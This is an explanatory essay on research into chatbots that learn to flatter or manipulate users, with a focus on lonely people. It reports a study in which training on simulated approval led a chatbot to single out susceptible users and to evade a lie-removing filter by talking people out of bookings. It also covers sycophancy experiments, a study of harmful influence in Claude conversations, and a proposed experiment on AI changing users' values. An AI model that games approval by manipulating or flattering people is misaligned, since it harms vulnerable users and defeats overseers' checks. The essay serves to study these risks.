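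A small group of susceptible users can be enough for training to produce harmful replies, because a chatbot can treat different people differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are susceptible and give a harmful reply 1 point more than good advice, while all other users give it 1 point less. Giving harmful replies to everyone would lower the average score by 0.96. Giving them only to the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02, a tiny gain that nothing else in the score offsets.

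This matters for an AI meant to help lonely people, because it would learn who is lonely, who has nobody else to ask and who believes what it tells them. It could use that knowledge to find somebody the right friend, but also to pick out the people who would be easiest to satisfy in some other way.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the retrained chatbot scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but didn't reduce the harm by much, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

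Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk people out of making them. Filtering out the lies left the reward in place, and training produced another method that the second model was less likely to remove.

The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users, and the researchers decided what these simulated users would approve of. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful after the same training, so the result isn't limited to one chatbot. But it applies to real products only if some real users reward replies that are bad for them.

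### People like to hear that they are right

There is good evidence that chatbots are *sycophantic*, meaning that they tend to agree with people or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 widely used models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than humans did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Other readers had judged these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51% of the posts.

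Researchers have also measured how sycophantic replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, take other steps to repair the relationship or change their behaviour. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. A sycophantic reply made them 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. Whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference.

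Of these results, this one bears most directly on whether AI could displace real relationships. Ann, Ben and Cat came to enjoy walking together only after some awkward outings. If each had gone home from the first outing to a chatbot that agreed the other two were impossible to get along with, they might never have arranged a second.

But the experiments measured people's intentions straight after a single exchange and didn't track whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. They also compared two chatbots without including a group that had no chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the more honest one making people readier to apologise. If so, an AI that reminds people of the other side of a quarrel could help them keep their friends.

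Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view, which fits this possibility.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings would therefore train it to flatter people, even if no one there wanted that. The users simulated by Williams and colleagues had a more extreme form of this preference.

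### Judgements, habits and values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Their study, led from Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read and rated the conversations, checking whether the chatbot might distort what users believed about reality, how they made value judgements, or how they acted.

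A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A severe risk to value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of these kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An AI whose job was to satisfy people's social wants would spend nearly all its time on the riskier subjects.

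Value judgements were typically at risk when users asked the chatbot whether they had been wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot replied with confident labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users usually accepted them. This is worrying, but accepting a judgement about someone's behaviour is different from changing one's values. A woman who accepts a chatbot's judgement that her boyfriend is manipulative has probably always disliked manipulation.

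Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. They warn that this doesn't prove there were no cases involving value judgements, because they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

A count like this would also miss value manipulation for a more basic reason. The clearest signs of distorted actions came from people who sent a message the chatbot had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret shows that they still had the values the message went against. Somebody whose values had changed to fit the message would have nothing to regret. The researchers might therefore never have a reason to count the altered Cat, even if she talked to a chatbot every day.

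The study gives more evidence of changed habits. Some users consulted the chatbot before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Some avoided friends, family or therapists even though the chatbot recommended talking to them. In those conversations the chatbot seems to have replaced other people, but its advice suggests it wasn't trying to isolate users.

Surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. According to Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers report talking to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations. "Instead" suggests that the AI replaced someone, but some of these teenagers might otherwise have talked to no one. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, rather than result from using them. To separate these explanations, researchers need to assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to, then follow both groups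 long enough to see what happens to their friendships.

Just as participants had preferred flattery, Claude's users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and that developers use as a source of reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes ranked the riskier one higher. Among the conversations that users rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Training on approval may have made the chatbot worse, but the rise could also have come from different people sending in ratings, or from users trusting AI with more personal matters.

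### Designed influence and learned influence

When a companion app pleads with its user not to log off, a designer may have written that line or told the model to keep people talking. Alternatively, training on the length of conversations may have made such lines more frequent without anyone asking for them. The user reads the same words in each case, but only the last case supports the efficiency argument. The others are ordinary commercial pressure, in which the company does the optimising and the AI carries out its instructions.

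Much of the evidence so far concerns influence that researchers or users asked for. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade, Cheng and colleagues set up a chatbot to flatter, and the users in Anthropic's study mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. Flattery in commercial chatbots is only partly deliberate. Training on people's ratings can produce it unintentionally, but once a company knows about it, leaving it in is a commercial decision. Companies have little reason to remove it, because users prefer flattery and return to chatbots that provide it.

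The simulated therapy conversations are the clearest case of learned influence. Nobody told the chatbot to treat gullible users differently, and it hadn't done so before the training. The result is convincing because the same model was tested before and after training, with the same instructions. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for a commercial product, because they would need its earlier versions and the instructions its designers gave it.

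### CelestAI and the systems people built

An AI that learns to influence people need not resemble CelestAI. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman recalls that when *Friendship is Optimal* came out, people expected an AI to reason in symbols and try to maximise a *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a number. They expected somebody to write a first version that could improve its own source code. Because human values are complicated and easy to get wrong, they thought the formula would probably leave something out, and the AI's goals would conflict with what people want. Iceman now considers the story a product of its time.

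The forum post *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* argues that many very high estimates of the danger from AI come from a time when people could barely imagine an advanced AI that didn't maximise a utility function. Current systems might work differently, though the post allows that they could still have hidden goals, or that people could lose control of them for other reasons.

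Iceman is right that CelestAI is a poor picture of how today's chatbots work. Developers train a chatbot to predict text and then adjust it with examples and rewards, rather than giving it a formula to maximise, such as "satisfy everybody's values". The retrained therapy chatbot had no such formula, yet it learned to single out susceptible users. Training did the optimising by making replies that earned approval more common. A system can therefore behave as though it wanted approval without representing approval as a goal or weighing its options.

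Such a system probably lacks foresight. The researchers' method found harmful replies by sampling different ones at random and reinforcing those that users liked. This works when users approve of a reply at once. It works badly for discovering a ten-week plan to make Cat enjoy solitude, because the first nine weeks may bring no approval, and random sampling will hardly ever produce the whole plan. The argument that relies on a long horizon is much more plausible for a system that can plan.

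*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, another forum post, argues that highly capable AI may well be of that kind. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) If an AI achieves something impressive, something must explain how it found the right actions. One possible explanation is that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. The post points out that planning algorithms and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, exist to find actions that maximise an objective "by any means available". On this view, designers should expect ruthlessness unless something prevents it.

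Since Iceman wrote, developers have used reinforcement learning much more, including on tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. A system trained this way learns to take early steps for the sake of later ones. This makes real AI more like CelestAI, even if nobody writes down a utility function.

But what a system is rewarded for matters as much as how far ahead it plans. Changing what people value won't help a repaired program pass its tests. The influence incentive appears when the reward depends on people over a long period, for example on whether users are still contented subscribers after a year. A system that had learned to plan by writing software, and then received that reward, would be much closer to CelestAI than any chatbot in these studies. Whether it would change its users' values would still depend on what else it could do to keep them contented.

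### An experiment that offers the choice

An experiment could offer a system that choice directly. Its participants could be people like the lonely man, who have recently moved to a town and want company. Each week, an AI would choose one of four things to do for each participant:

- introduce them to another participant;
- offer them a conversation with a chatbot companion;
- send them messages encouraging them to enjoy time alone;
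- leave them alone.

The researchers would train several versions of the AI, varying how they score it and how many weeks of results they count. They would score some versions by the participants' weekly ratings of their social lives, which is a current-values objective. For the others, each participant would say at the start what they wanted, such as two friends to walk with, and the score would measure how much of that they had. Within each group, the researchers would count results over four weeks for some versions and over 26 for others.

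The earlier formulas then give predictions that the experiment could test. Suppose the messages make people rate their weeks 1 point lower than introductions would for the first three weeks, because they draw attention to being alone. After that, suppose they make people rate their weeks 0.5 points higher. Over *T* weeks, for any *T* of at least three, the messages gain

0.5 × (*T* − 3) − 3

points compared with introductions, which is positive only when *T* is greater than nine. An AI that gets the weekly ratings should introduce people if it looks four weeks ahead, and send the messages if it looks 26 weeks ahead, because it then gains 8.5 points. An AI scored by what people originally wanted should introduce them at either horizon, provided that the messages do nothing to help them find friends. If adding more participants improved the weekly rating of introductions by 0.5, the later advantage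 of the messages would disappear, and no horizon would be long enough to favour them.

The researchers would have to begin with simulated participants, but a simulation alone could easily mislead them. If it assumed that anyone can be persuaded to stop wanting friends, a good enough optimiser would persuade everyone. The researchers could still learn whether current training methods can discover a plan that starts with three bad weeks. To find out whether the plan would work on people, they would need real figures for how much an introduction helps, how often it fails and how long the effect of the messages lasts. They could get these from a trial that assigns the four options at random instead of letting an AI choose.

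A trial of roughly this size is practical. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots, about eleven per person each day. Its measures included problematic use of chatbots and emotional dependence on them, and it examined how these relate to loneliness. The new trial could use the same measures. It should also record why each person wants company and how much they already see other people, since a chatbot's effects can vary considerably with both. But it would have to last longer. In the example, the messages overtake introductions only after the ninth week, so a four-week trial would find that introductions work better and miss the reversal.

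An experiment that might talk lonely people out of wanting friends could harm them. The researchers could reduce the risk by writing and checking every message in advance, so that the AI only chooses between them. They could also tell participants at the start that some messages will recommend solitary pastimes, let them opt out at any time, and offer introductions at the end to everyone who still wants them. These precautions would make the messages less like covert manipulation, and the trial would probably underestimate what an AI could do without them.

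Weekly ratings wouldn't be enough to distinguish a change in values from a passing mood or resignation. The researchers could also offer each participant a choice between a place on a group walk and a ticket for an outing alone, at the start, at the end and six months after the messages stop. Someone who had come to prefer solitude would take the ticket, and would still prefer it six months later, whereas someone who had only given up hope of finding friends would probably take the walk.

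The researchers could also show participants the messages they received, explain why the AI chose those messages, and ask whether they want the change undone. Those who now love solitude will probably say no, as the altered Cat would, so the researchers should also ask everyone before the first message whether they would accept such a change.
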